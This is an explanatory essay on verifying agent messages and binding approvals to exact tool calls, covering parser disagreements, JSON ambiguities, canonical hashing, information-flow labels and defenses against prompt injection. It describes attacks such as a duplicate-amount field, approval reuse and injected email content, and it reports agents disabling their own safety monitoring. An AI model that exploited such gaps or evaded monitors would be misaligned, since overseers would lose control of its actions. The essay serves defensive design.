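A dialect must declare limits on nesting depth (at most 64 levels), the size of an expanded message (at most 8,192 characters) and the time needed to verify the dialect (at most one second). The time limit is an odd choice for a language meant to guarantee agreement, because a dialect could fail verification on a slow machine and pass on a fast one. This should rarely matter, since the slowest of the three checks took about two microseconds in O'Connor's benchmarks.

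No dialect can redefine the eight core types, so a new dialect can't change what `tell` means after developers have built a monitor that relies on it.

These rules restrict what a template can do, but they don't explain why the language stays deterministic. Two deterministic languages can combine into one that isn't. For example, one language might contain strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, and another might contain strings of a's followed by twice as many b's. A machine with one stack can check the first kind by removing an a from the stack for every b, and the second by removing an a for every second b. If it has to accept both kinds, the a's don't indicate which method to use. A label at the front, such as `one:` or `two:`, solves the problem.

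CBCL labels every message that uses a dialect with the word `lang` and the dialect's name. The parser reads the label and switches to that dialect's rules, so installing a dialect adds a branch to the parser without making parsing ambiguous. This requires every dialect in an agent to have a different name.

An earlier specification of the language, O'Connor's Internet-Draft *CBCL* (2025), gives another reason, which relies on the claim that deterministic languages stay deterministic when one replaces their symbols with strings from other deterministic languages. That claim is false in general, because replacing the labels `one:` and `two:` with nothing brings back the combined language that isn't deterministic. The 2026 paper uses the argument from labels, which is sound and which O'Connor checked by computer.

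### One payment and one malformed request

The payment request has 40 characters. The parser reads them from left to right, using its stack to match the parentheses. It produces a tree whose outer list contains `lang`, `payments` and an inner list, and the inner list contains `pay-invoice` and two whole numbers. The next step uses the word `lang` to classify the message as one in a dialect. The expander then looks up the template in `payments` and fills in the two numbers:

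```
(tell @ledger
  (payment-order :invoice 4417 :cents 25000 :currency EUR)
  :domain payments)
```

Now suppose the agent adds a word at the end:

```
(lang payments (pay-invoice 4417 25000)) urgent
```

A lenient parser might stop at the last parenthesis and return a normal payment. Another might keep `urgent` as an instruction. CBCL's parser requires the text to end where the message ends, so it returns an error instead of a tree, and no part of the request reaches the expander or the ledger. The recipient should answer with an `error` message that gives the reason.

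CBCL is much less strict about values. A template's parameters have names but no types, so `(pay-invoice "the usual" 25000)` is also valid in the dialect, as is a request with the invoice and the amount swapped. The Internet-Draft allows a template to test a value's type but doesn't require it. The office agent's three-line payment grammar would reject both requests. O'Connor suggests that typed parameters could be added without making the language more complex.

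A dialect can't express some checks. A template can't add up the lines of an invoice, for example, or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier message. If a monitor sent a `reply` approving a payment that nobody had requested, the message could be valid CBCL, and other software would have to catch the mistake.

### What the 176 theorems prove

With help from AI assistants, O'Connor wrote a version of CBCL in Lean, a programming language that also checks mathematical proofs. This version contains 176 machine-checked theorems with no unproved steps. Of these, 51 are about writing messages out as text, 50 about the argument that dialects keep the language deterministic, and 26 about the parser.

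The parser has a budget of four steps per character plus one extra step, which comes to 161 steps for the payment request. One theorem shows that the parser finishes within this budget on any text, so damaged or hostile input can't send it into an endless loop.

Two more theorems cover soundness, which means that a program accepts only valid messages, and completeness, which means that it accepts all of them. For every e and m, they prove that

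parseMessage(e) = m if and only if ValidMsgGrammar(e, m).

Here m is the classified message, but e is a tree that the parser has already built, so the theorems cover the step from tree to message and not the earlier step from characters to tree. For the earlier step, the paper describes proofs that the parser stops, that any tree it returns is well formed, and that certain items are unchanged after being written out and read again. The last of these is proved for ordinary words in general, but only for specific examples of numbers, quoted text and lists. A parser that misread a few large numbers could still satisfy all of these properties.

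A disagreement about characters can arise before either the soundness or the completeness theorem applies, so O'Connor goes too far in writing that soundness and completeness eliminate disagreements between the formal specification and the implementation.

### Free text, missing meaning and a second parser

An agent that uses CBCL can still write this:

```
(tell @ledger "Please settle 4417 today, the full 250 euros.")
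```

Every correct parser will agree on which characters are between the quotation marks, but putting a sentence inside quotation marks and parentheses doesn't make its meaning clearer. O'Connor argues that CBCL keeps an agent's parser from confusing instructions with data. This protects a program that never interprets the quoted text, but a language model receiving the message will read that text along with everything else. A stricter payment language would leave out quoted text, but agents could then pass along less information.

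The meaning of actions is outside CBCL too. Its guarantees end once the template has been expanded and don't cover how the tools behind it behave. This makes O'Connor's comparison with other protocols uneven. The paper places CBCL among the deterministic context-free languages and the Model Context Protocol in the most powerful class, because the latter's tools may run arbitrary code, but CBCL messages could invoke the same tools. The Model Context Protocol's messages are in JSON, which is also deterministic context-free. Developers who use JSON with strict schemas, and who settle details such as how to handle repeated names, already have much of what CBCL offers, but they lack its proofs and its ability to add vocabulary while agents are running.

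Hyland-Wood and colleagues point out that CBCL limits the language only at the parser. Their own system, CoordX, also limits the computation that interprets a message. Its users keep a shared record and attach a type to it, which is a short document with rules about who may add what. In their example of a document that needs several approvals, under one rule only the next approver can add a decision. Each rule can use only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they start, so every check finishes. A formal check can therefore cover the order of approvals, though not the effect of a payment. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also warn that a check that finishes can still take a great deal of computation.

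Even a complete proof about the Lean parser wouldn't cover another program. CBCL's main library is separate, hand-written Rust code, and O'Connor compares it with the Lean parser only by testing. Anyone who writes a third parser will probably start from the Internet-Draft, which contains the full grammar. As printed, that grammar allows a word to consist entirely of digits, so `25000` is both a word and a number. The Lean version treats it as a number. Decimals could cause parsers to disagree, because the Internet-Draft accepts `250.00` as a number, while the Lean version's listed types include only whole numbers and its description of an ordinary word seems to fit `250.00`. The payment dialect avoids this problem by counting in cents.

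Dialects can also cause the monitor and the executor to interpret the same request differently. Suppose the monitor's copy of `payments` expects the invoice first and the executor's copy expects the amount first. The monitor approves 250.00 EUR for invoice 4417, and the executor pays 44.17 EUR on invoice 25000. Both copies satisfy all three rules, and both parsers build the same tree. O'Connor identifies each dialect by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its full text, and an agent refuses a second dialect with the same name and a different hash. But a request contains only the name, so this check can't reveal that two agents installed different versions. CoordX avoids the problem because each record refers to its type by fingerprint. CBCL could do the same, or the guard could expand the request once and give the result to the monitor and the executor.

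Monitoring may also not need self-extension, which was designed for open networks where no one controls all the agents. A company that runs both an agent and its monitor can update them on the same day. Adoption of CBCL offers little evidence either way, because it is a one-author project and O'Connor reports only the project's own uses. These are five example dialects with 37 message types and a proof of concept that sends messages over a public relay network. The Internet-Draft was due to expire in May 2026. In it, O'Connor thanks von Hippel and Miyazono for discussions, so their paper and CBCL aren't fully independent arguments for the same approach.

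### Proofs that reach the other end

Verified parsers existed before CBCL. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2026) lists six earlier projects and proves the correctness of software that keeps a model's output within a grammar. More recent work shows how much such proofs can help when a second program reads the same message.

*VUPER* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) verified a parser for a compact format that mobile networks and connected vehicles use. It then compared that parser with 11 others, seven open-source and four commercial, and found 20 types of inconsistency, although all the parsers were supposed to follow the same written standard. The proof gave testers a reliable reference, which ordinary comparisons between programs lack, but it didn't fix the other parsers.

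A good format needs more than D(E(M)) = M, the condition that decoding returns the message the sender encoded. It also has to satisfy

E(D(b)) = b for every byte string b that the decoder accepts,

so that no message has two encodings. Zhou and colleagues had to relax this second condition because phones must accept messages from newer networks. An older phone skips fields it doesn't recognise, and those fields disappear if it encodes the message again. The same flexibility would be dangerous in a monitor, which could skip a new field that the executor acts on. A monitor should refuse unknown fields, even though this means updating both programs together.

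Generating both parsers from one definition is a more direct solution. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (Ramananandro, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for CBOR, a binary format similar to JSON. A developer writes a schema, and the tool checks that each valid message has one reading and one encoding. It then generates a parser and an encoder in C or Rust, with proofs that they are correct. Their general CBOR library is about as fast as unverified ones and uses about as much memory. Bloomberg is also working to bring verified code into everyday software. In the LangSec Workshop's *Abstracts* (2026), Joomy Korkut describes a tool that translates verified programs, including parsers, into C++.

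Other researchers have extended proofs from reading a request to deciding whether to allow it. *Agenra* (2026) presents a policy language with a verified core that checks an agent's tool calls before they run, even if the agent is trying to break the rules. It relies on the application to describe each tool's effects correctly, and it can't enforce a requirement that the policy's author forgot.

*Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (Iammongkol, Huang and Eyers, 2026) turns the access decision itself into a parsing problem. Its gate for web requests copies the request, the user's role and permissions, and up to eight rules into a 75-byte block. A parser accepts the block only if at least one rule allows the request and the user is within a rate limit. The gate can therefore enforce a limit on queries, which a grammar for single requests could not do. A machine-checked proof shows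 that the generated code applies these conditions correctly to every possible block. Administrators can change the rules without a new proof, and the gate refuses every request if there are no rules.

The method scales poorly with the number of rules. In separate tests, verification took 19 seconds and 1.3 gigabytes of memory with eight rules, and ran out of memory with 32. The proof also depends on a small piece of unverified code that copies the data into place.

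A larger limitation for the office agent is that Iammongkol and colleagues' gate passes the body of the request to the application without using it in the decision. The body would normally contain the invoice number and the amount. The gate's rules cover the web address, the method and the sender's permissions, so it could still establish that the agent may submit payments.

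## The case for approving the exact action that will run

Iammongkol and colleagues' gate checks who may submit a payment but not which payment it is. Even if it checked the invoice number and the amount, the executor could later work from a different copy of the request. Several designs from 2026 therefore require the monitor to judge the same object that the executor runs, and its approval to be valid only for that object. Security engineers call this binding the approval to the action.

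Binding also means a developer doesn't have to prove that two parsers agree. When the monitor and the executor each parse the agent's text, their parsers have to agree on everything that the guard lets through. If one trusted program parses the text and everything after it works from the result, there is no second parse to compare. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, found that 43 of 55 pairs of deployed tool-call parsers read at least one test input differently, and that a shared parse removed the problem in their tests.

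### What the JSON standard leaves open

Most tool calls use JSON, so its loose ends matter here. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, sets out the current internet standard, known as RFC 8259. The standard recommends that the names within an object be unique but doesn't require it. The agent could therefore send this:

```
{"tool": "pay_invoice", "invoice": 4417, "amount": "250.00",
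 "amount": "2500.00", "currency": "EUR"}
```

Many parsers keep only the last amount, some report an error, and some pass both to the application. Bray calls the result "unpredictable". If the monitor receives both amounts and checks the first, it approves 250 EUR, but an executor that keeps the last one pays 2,500 EUR. In October 2025 a reader pointed out that ECMA-404, a second standard for the same format, does not recommend unique names. The RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025) lists the report as rejected, so unique names are still only recommended.

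A monitor and an executor can also interpret the same number differently, and this mismatch is harder to notice. The standard lets each program limit the range and precision of the numbers it accepts, and many programs store every number in a 64-bit format that is exact for whole numbers only up to 2^53 − 1, about nine quadrillion. Such an executor would treat the account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 as the same account, while a monitor with exact arithmetic would treat them as different accounts.

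Two parsers can both follow the JSON standard, RFC 8259, and still interpret the same text differently. JSON allows a character to be written in several ways, so a program that compares two names before decoding them may treat identical names as different. It also allows half of a two-part character code to appear alone, and programs may then compute different lengths for the same text. Finally, the standard lets parsers accept extensions that aren't JSON.

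### What canonical JSON settles

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define a single way of writing any given piece of JSON data. Their scheme, RFC 8785, forbids repeated names and removes the spaces between items. It sorts the fields of every object by name, leaves lists in their original order, fixes one spelling for each number and each character, and stores the result in one text encoding. The ordinary payment request, with a single amount, becomes these 72 bytes:

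```
{"amount":"250.00","currency":"EUR","invoice":4417,"tool":"pay_invoice"}
```

An agent that puts the currency first, or writes each field on its own line, gets the same 72 bytes.

The scheme can't undo errors that a parser has already made. Rundgren and colleagues' sample code works on data that another program has parsed. If that program silently dropped one of two amounts, the code will produce a clean canonical form for a request that had two readings. It will do the same if the parser rounded a long account number. Adding canonical JSON to a lenient parser therefore doesn't fix these errors, because the parser itself has to reject such requests.

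The scheme also standardizes only how a value is written, not what it means. Rundgren and colleagues put sums of money in quotation marks, as text, because the usual number format can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. But `"250.00"` and `"250.0"` then have different canonical forms, although they are the same sum, so the payment schema has to require two decimal places. Accented letters have a similar problem, since an é can be one character or an e followed by an accent, and the scheme leaves both as they are by design.

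If two different actions share a canonical form, an approval for the first also works for the second, which is dangerous. Having two forms for the same action is mostly a nuisance, since at worst it leads to a second request for approval. A loose equality test can also let an approval carry over to a different action. Python, for example, treats `true` and `1` as equal. *PCM* (2026), which describes a protocol for messages that carry their own evidence, reports a case where this made approval of one set of arguments count as approval of another. It proposes comparing canonical forms instead, where `true` and `1` stay distinct.

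### One payment from request to log

A developer can combine these pieces in a gateway, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and that the agent can't alter. For the payment, it would work like this:

1. **Parse once.** The gateway parses the agent's text into a structure, and no later program goes back to the text.
2. **Reject anything with more than one reading.** A second `amount`, a number too long to store exactly, half a character or a word after the closing bracket all end the process. The gateway doesn't attempt repairs.
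3. **Keep only the approved fields.** The gateway copies the tool, invoice, amount and currency into a new object. It refuses a request with a field it doesn't recognise. If the agent may attach an explanation, that stays outside the object.
4. **Write the canonical form**, the 72 bytes above.
5. **Compute the hash.** The usual function, SHA-256, turns the 72 bytes into a 256-bit fingerprint, h. Changing one digit of the amount gives an unrelated fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
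6. **Judge that object.** The monitor sees the canonical object and whatever context it needs, such as the ledger's entry for invoice 4417.
7. **Issue a single-use approval.** It contains h, an identifier that no earlier approval has had, an expiry time and a signature.
8. **Execute the stored object.** The guard checks the signature and the expiry time, marks the identifier as used, and gives the executor the object that the gateway stored in step 4. If the agent sends its request again with 2500.00 in it, the hash no longer matches and nothing runs.
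9. **Log what ran**, with h, the identifier and the bank's answer.

In step 8, the guard has to mark the approval as used before the payment goes out. If it marked the approval afterward, a crash between the two actions would leave a valid approval for a payment the bank had already made. Marking it first risks leaving a used approval and no payment, which is easier to fix.

This makes the problem of two parsers much smaller but doesn't eliminate it, because the bank still has to parse the order it receives. The bank's parser has to agree with the gateway only on orders the executor writes in one fixed form, instead of on every string an agent might produce.

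### Four designs

Four designs from 2026 follow most of this procedure. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a checkpoint that converts every kind of tool call to one common form. The design in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also checks where each value in a request came from. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) presents a gateway that focuses mainly on the person who approves. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) reports an attempt to measure how much each safeguard contributes.

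| Design | Who decides | What one approval covers | What stops a second use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatmi | Policy rules, plus a person for deferred actions | The action's hash, the policy version and the state of the system | One final decision per hash |
| Santos-Grueiro | Policy rules | Each protected field, the effect, and whether the action may happen now | A ledger that spends the permission before the action runs |
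| Kodathala and colleagues | Policy rules, then a person with a phone | The hash of the complete call, including who asked and in which session | The gateway marks the approval as used before it runs the stored call |
| Jing | Policy rules, plus a person for unclear cases | The exact bytes that will run | The executor itself records the use |

#### How far a common form can stretch

Fatmi's canonical action has seven parts: the actor, the system, the operation, the resource, the parameters, how far the effects could reach, and the environment. The checkpoint hashes the canonical action and evaluates it against the current policy and system state, and the same three inputs always give the same decision. The executor runs an action only if it comes with a signed permit for that hash. When a person approves an action, the approval changes the recorded state, and the checkpoint evaluates the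 action again before it can run.

The requirement that all requests with the same effect get the same canonical form is ambitious. In Fatmi's example, these requests include two JSON objects with different field names and the English sentence "Deploy the payments service to production." A table is enough to translate one set of field names into another, but free English has to be interpreted. A mistake in interpretation happens before the hash, so every later step will protect the wrong action. For payments, it is safer to refuse prose and make the agent fill in the fields.

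Fatmi's tests ran on a single computer. Repeating one canonicalisation 10,000 times always gave the same hash, and the median decision took 2.2 milliseconds. When 64 parallel workers submitted a million copies of one action, it never ran twice. That is a strong result for duplicate requests, but the system identifies duplicates by the action's hash alone, so a company that wants two identical train tickets would have to add something like an order number to tell them apart, as invoice payments already do.

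Fatmi defines coverage as the share of attempts that did not end in an action running without a valid permit. It was 0.9993 in normal operation. Taken literally, this means seven attempts in 10,000 ended in an action running without a valid permit, which the system is meant to make impossible. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests that the test program introduced on purpose. That may be right, but it means the figure can't be used as evidence that the system blocks every action without a valid permit.

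#### Authority for each field

A request can be canonical and valid but still contain a value that should not be there. Suppose the office agent's payment request also has a field for the supplier's bank account. Checking the request against a schema can confirm that the account number is well formed, but not whether it came from the company's supplier register or from a recent email.

Santos-Grueiro's system, CXI, gives each field a rule about which sources may determine its value. Text that outsiders can write, such as an email, has no authority by default. Trusted code can check one value from such text and release that value to one named field. For the office agent, the email might supply the invoice number if the code finds that number in the ledger. The email could never supply the bank account or a statement that somebody has approved the payment. The agent may still quote the email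 in a comment, where it counts only as text.

The payment would then pass six boundary steps in a fixed order. CXI first writes the action in canonical form, as a manifest. It then checks the authority behind every protected field, and after that the effect. A payment's values nearly determine its effect, but for a change to program code the system has to compute the resulting files and authorise them. The fourth step checks whether the action may happen at this moment, given the budget, the schedule and any earlier attempts. A ledger then marks that permission as used and returns a one-time lease, and the action runs with the lease through the only path open to it. The field, effect and timing permissions all refer to the same manifest, so nobody can combine permissions from different actions.

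In a test with 400 tasks on code repositories, the agents completed 231 safely. Another 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because nothing authorised the effect, and 35 because the approved action didn't do the job. In the 266 tasks that got as far as running something, Santos-Grueiro observed no action that ran without authority for its fields, effect or timing. By the usual statistical rule, the true rate could still be about 1%. A major drawback was that a third of the tasks ended before anything could run.

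A separate test compared CXI with a schema alone on 192 cases. An unauthorised action ran in every case with only the schema and in none with CXI. Santos-Grueiro built these cases to contain the problem, so they don't measure how common it is, but they show that a stricter grammar would not have helped, because the requests were already well formed.

Explicit authority is useful even without hostile emails. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that agents had weakened OpenAI's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. OpenAI had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tending to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). Most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own monitor came from wrongly assuming that the user had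 agreed. If only the user or a policy can set the permission field, the monitor doesn't have to infer permission from a conversation.

Telling the agent to ask first is no substitute for requiring approval of the exact action. Jing gave three language models a prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action and had them decide whether to go ahead. The models allowed 349 of 447 dangerous operations. This count includes cases where the model asked for confirmation, since Jing assumes that an agent working alone would grant its own request. The models often made inconsistent decisions when given the same case five times.

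Explicit authority takes work to set up, and the gate enforces the policy as written, including any mistakes. For 24 kinds of action, Santos-Grueiro's policies had to classify 149 fields. The first review found 18 problems, nine of them serious. Some fields that could change an action's effect had no rule.

### Why an approval should work only once

The old accounting principle of separation of duties bars the person who proposes a payment from also approving it. Jing applied it to an agent that runs commands and changes files on a Windows computer. One component drafts actions, a second judges them against 17 rules, a third runs them and a fourth reviews the log.

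The first version tied each approval to a description of the intended action, but the system ran a separate file that could change after approval. Design review had missed this gap. Jing fixed it by hashing the file at approval and again just before running it. In 31 tests of the approval mechanism, the second check raised the number of blocked attempts from 19 (61.3%) to 28 (90.3%).

A later version still accepted some approvals that the agent had already used, blocking only 77.8% of attempts at reuse. Limiting each approval to a single use raised this to 100%. The reuse tests came from the same group of 31, so the percentages rest on very few cases. The change is more convincing than the numbers, because a guard that records every use can reject an approval that has already been used. Jing also notes that the flaw was easy to overlook, since the log showed an ordinary approved action and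 only a test that ran the action twice exposed it.

Software that developers already use often lacks both protections. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the programs that run an agent and pause it for approval. Of the eight entries where they could measure whether an approval was bound to the action, four failed, three passed, and one passed only as long as nobody could write to its stored sessions. OpenAI's Agents SDK, which rejects a resumed call if its arguments have changed, was among those that passed. In five entries, an approval worked only once in normal use but could be reused if someone restored an earlier state of the run.

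Single use inside the gateway doesn't guarantee a single payment. If the connection to the bank fails after the order has gone out, the gateway can't determine whether the bank acted on it. Santos-Grueiro promises only that the ledger won't admit the same action twice. Preventing a second payment also requires the receiving system to cooperate, for example by ignoring a second order with the same identifier.

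Binding also did less for overall safety in Jing's tests than its prominence in the design might suggest. In 117 tests where the agent expressed a forbidden action in an unusual way, 30.8% of the actions got through, with or without the second hash check. This would be expected, because a hash guarantees that the approved action is the one that runs, whether or not the approval was wise. In a simulation, adding an operating-system sandbox, which limits the files a program can touch, reduced the share to 7.7%. On the real sandbox, five of 66 usable tests had an effect, about the same rate, but they weren't the five that the simulation had predicted.

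The sandbox also led the complete system to refuse six of 54 harmless tasks. In each case, the rules approved an action that the sandbox then stopped, because the two had different lists of folders where the agent could write.

### What a human approver sees

Binding helps people only if they know what they are approving. European payment rules already address this for online banking. The code a customer enters must be linked to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. Kodathala and colleagues extend the idea from two fields to every argument of an agent's request.

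The gateway writes the complete call in canonical JSON and hashes it. If the policy requires approval, the gateway sends the agent only an identifier. The user opens a page on their phone that describes the action and approves it with a passkey, a cryptographic key stored on the phone. The phone signs a value computed from the hash, the identifier and a random number. The gateway then runs the call it stored, and anyone with the user's public key can later verify the signature.

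The card takes all its trusted content from the stored call. The card's title lists every recipient. Each value appears in quotation marks with its type, so that text and numbers don't look alike. Invisible characters appear as visible codes, very long values are cut short with a warning, and names that the agent chose go in their own section. The agent's explanation appears in a closed box labeled "untrusted". These rules would have prevented the trick in Ali and Smith's survey, where a file's name seemed to be part of the warning about it.

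Kodathala and colleagues tested the card on 15 language models acting as approvers, a job that some companies already give to models. Each model judged 23 requests that differed from the user's task and 11 that were harmless. The models refused 30% of the bad requests when they saw only the agent's own description, and 98% with the card. Part of that difference follows from how the test works, since some of the descriptions left out whatever was wrong, so the approver couldn't object to it. But the argument for the card is also that an agent's description can leave out such details.

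The models refused none of the harmless requests when they saw the description, and 16% when they saw the card. Most of these refusals occurred because the experiment mistakenly used placeholder text where a real message would be. Excluding those refusals, the rate is about 2%.

Kodathala and colleagues simulated human approvers with assumed error rates instead of testing people, so the results are useful for comparing designs but can't predict how often a real approver would notice a wrong payee. A simulated approver who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible let through 54% of the bad requests, with or without the card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%, but the language models did about equally well with and without it. Until someone tests people, leaving the explanation out looks like the safer choice.

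Showing only the payee and the amount, as the European rules require, also did worse than showing everything. With one simulated approver, 20% of the bad requests succeeded, compared with 6% when the full card was shown. The short version might be enough for the office agent's payments, because there is little else to show, but it would leave out more of an email, which has a subject, a body and possibly several recipients.

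Showing the card on a separate phone made no measurable difference compared with showing it on the agent's own computer. But none of the experiments interfered with that computer's display, so they couldn't have revealed the benefit of a phone that still works when the computer is compromised. Another argument for the phone is that it produces a signature other people can check, which none of the ten runtimes in the audit does.

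Approval is also less useful when there are many requests. The gateway limits how many requests an agent can make and locks it out after three refusals, but in simulations a persistent agent still succeeded about half the time. Requesting approval less often helps only if the policy requires it at the right moments.

### What binding leaves unsolved

An approved action can become a different action if the world changes before it runs. The payment request contains the invoice number but not the supplier's bank account. If someone edits the account in the ledger between the approval and the payment, the same 72 bytes, with the same hash and a valid approval, send the money somewhere else. Including the account in the object fixes this, because changing the account then produces a new hash. Fatmi goes further and includes a fingerprint of the system's state, and Santos-Grueiro ties each approval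 to a particular snapshot of the data. But the more an approval covers, the more often an irrelevant change will cancel it. For payments, the supplier's account and the invoice's status are probably enough. A short expiry time reduces the risk further but doesn't eliminate it.

A signature doesn't prove who used the key, so anyone who obtains the gateway's signing key can approve any action. Kodathala and colleagues checked their design with Tamarin, a program that searches for flaws in security protocols. Tamarin proved that nothing runs without the user's approval if three assumptions hold: the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, only the user can register a phone, and the approval page accurately shows what the user is signing. When they removed any one of these, Tamarin found a way for the protection to fail. The third assumption is needed because a phone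 signs a hash without displaying what it stands for, so the page could show one payment and obtain a signature for another.

All four designs also assume that the agent has no other way to act. A payment gateway offers no protection if the agent can find the bank's password in a configuration file. The log also needs protection from simultaneous writes. Jing's log lost 9.7% of its records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.3% when eight did, without any error message. Locking the file stopped the losses but made each write about four and a half times slower.

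Even if all of this works, the approved action can still be wrong. If the agent asks to pay invoice 4471 instead of 4417 and the monitor misses the error, the gateway will parse and hash the request, bind the approval to it, and pay the wrong supplier once. The gateway's accurate record makes the mistake easier to find and perhaps to reverse. Binding applies to one action at a time, so it can't catch harm caused by a combination of permitted actions. The gateway also sends a payment's memo line exactly as approved, including any message hidden in it.

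## The case for limiting how much information a message can carry

A payment's 140-character memo line could reveal another customer's balance to the supplier, even if every program in the chain reads the memo the same way. Some researchers therefore want to limit how much information a message can carry, as well as make it unambiguous.

The usual measure is capacity, the most information a message can carry. If a channel allows N different messages, its capacity is

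C = log₂ N bits.

A message that picks one of 40 open invoices carries log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits. A 140-character memo written with a set of 95 printable characters carries up to 140 × log₂ 95, or about 920, bits.

| What the agent may send | Possible messages | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of an invoice the user has already chosen | 1 | 0 bits |
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of the 40 open invoices | 40 | 5.3 bits |
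| Any invoice and amount in the payment grammar | Just under nine billion | 33.1 bits |
| One of the 40 invoices, with a memo | 40 × 95^140 | About 925 bits |

These figures are upper limits. An honest agent's memo would usually be predictable, such as "Invoice 4417", and the supplier would learn very little from it. But a designer worried about a hostile sender has to assume that the sender will use all the available capacity.

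A field adds no capacity if the receiver can compute it from the rest of the message. The amount has 999,900 possible values, so it can carry 19.9 bits if the guard accepts any well-formed amount. But if the guard accepts only the amount in the ledger, the field adds nothing to the choice of invoice. The company could also have its own software write the memo, such as "Invoice 4417", so that it adds no capacity either.

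The way a message is written can carry information too. An agent that may put four JSON fields in any order can write the same payment in 24 ways, and its choice of order can carry 4.6 bits, almost as much as the choice of invoice. Requiring a canonical form removes those extra bits.

Capacity adds up over repeated messages. If an agent makes ten requests and chooses freely among 40 invoices each time, its choices can carry 53 bits. Even if it must pay each of the 40 invoices exactly once, it can choose among 40! orders, which is about 159 bits, enough for 24 printable characters. If the accounting software sorts the payments by due date, the agent can't use their order to send information.

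The count also has to include whatever else the receiver can observe. *L3M* (2026) describes a system for running agents. In it, a separate model reads a web page and answers a question about it with one of three words, so the page can convey at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits to the agent per call. This bound holds only if the agent doesn't read the page itself and the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more.

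### Labels that follow the data

Capacity measures how much a message can carry but not where its content came from or who may see it. Information-flow control tracks both by attaching labels to data and updating them whenever a program combines or changes the data.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is public or secret. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter label of each kind. A supplier's email might be untrusted and public, and the company's ledger trusted and secret. A summary of both is then untrusted and secret. In mathematical terms the labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least label at or above both, called their join:

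(untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, secret) = (untrusted, secret).

Labels can also list people. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one document, and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read text derived from both. For integrity, by contrast, anyone who could have written either document counts as a possible author of the result.

A guard can then enforce two basic policies. It allows a consequential action only if both the choice of action and its arguments are trusted, and it releases information only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

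Labels get stricter at every step, however, and nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input a language model used. Its output therefore takes the join of the labels on everything it has read. After the office agent read one supplier's email, all its later requests would be untrusted, and it couldn't pay anyone.

A system can't do any work without ways to relax a label. Endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted, and declassification marks secret data as public. A check against the ledger or a person's approval might justify either step. So might the data's low capacity, since data that can take only a few values can carry little information.

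### One model reads and another acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes values between them.

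To summarise an email, the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`, the quarantined model writes it, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2`. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user. The privileged model receives only the variable names, so instructions planted in the email (prompt injection) never reach it.

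Willison allowed one exception, for cases where the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. He also called his solution "pretty bad", because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because an attacker could still persuade users to copy and paste harmful text.

The pattern protects the plan but not the values in it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind found this flaw. For example, a user might ask an assistant to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so anyone who can alter the notes can have the document sent elsewhere. The office agent would have the same problem with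 a supplier's bank account.

DeepMind's CaMeL system has the privileged model write the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads the data. A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from, so an address extracted from an email inherits the email's label. If that address is untrusted under the policy, the system can ask the user before sending anything. Willison likes that this design doesn't depend on recognising attacks. He argues that a detector that catches 99% of attacks is inadequate because attackers will look for the other 1%.

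FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues, doesn't fix the whole plan in advance. It hides a tool's result in a variable only when showing it would make the label on the agent's conversation stricter, so the agent can still read trusted fields. If the agent needs to learn something about hidden text, it asks a quarantined model, and constrained decoding forces the answer to be of a particular type.

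FIDES includes an answer's type in its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry, from yes-or-no answers to fixed lists of options to free text. A policy can then allow a consequential action based on an untrusted yes-or-no answer, because the untrusted text has only one bit of influence over the decision. The same policy can block actions based on untrusted free text.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, also let numbers through, on the grounds that a number can't contain an instruction. But an integer of unlimited size can encode text of any length, and so can a long list of small ones. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists for this reason. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) also requires a minimum and a maximum for every number.

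| Design | Yes-or-no answer or fixed choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's two models | The acting model may read it after a check | Stays in a variable |
| CaMeL | Keeps its source's label | Keeps its source's label |
| FIDES | A policy may accept it despite an untrusted source | Can't be the basis for a consequential action |
| Jacob and colleagues | The acting model may read it | Stays in a variable |
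| *Untrusted Content Masking* | The acting model may read it | The acting model may read it if the user approves |

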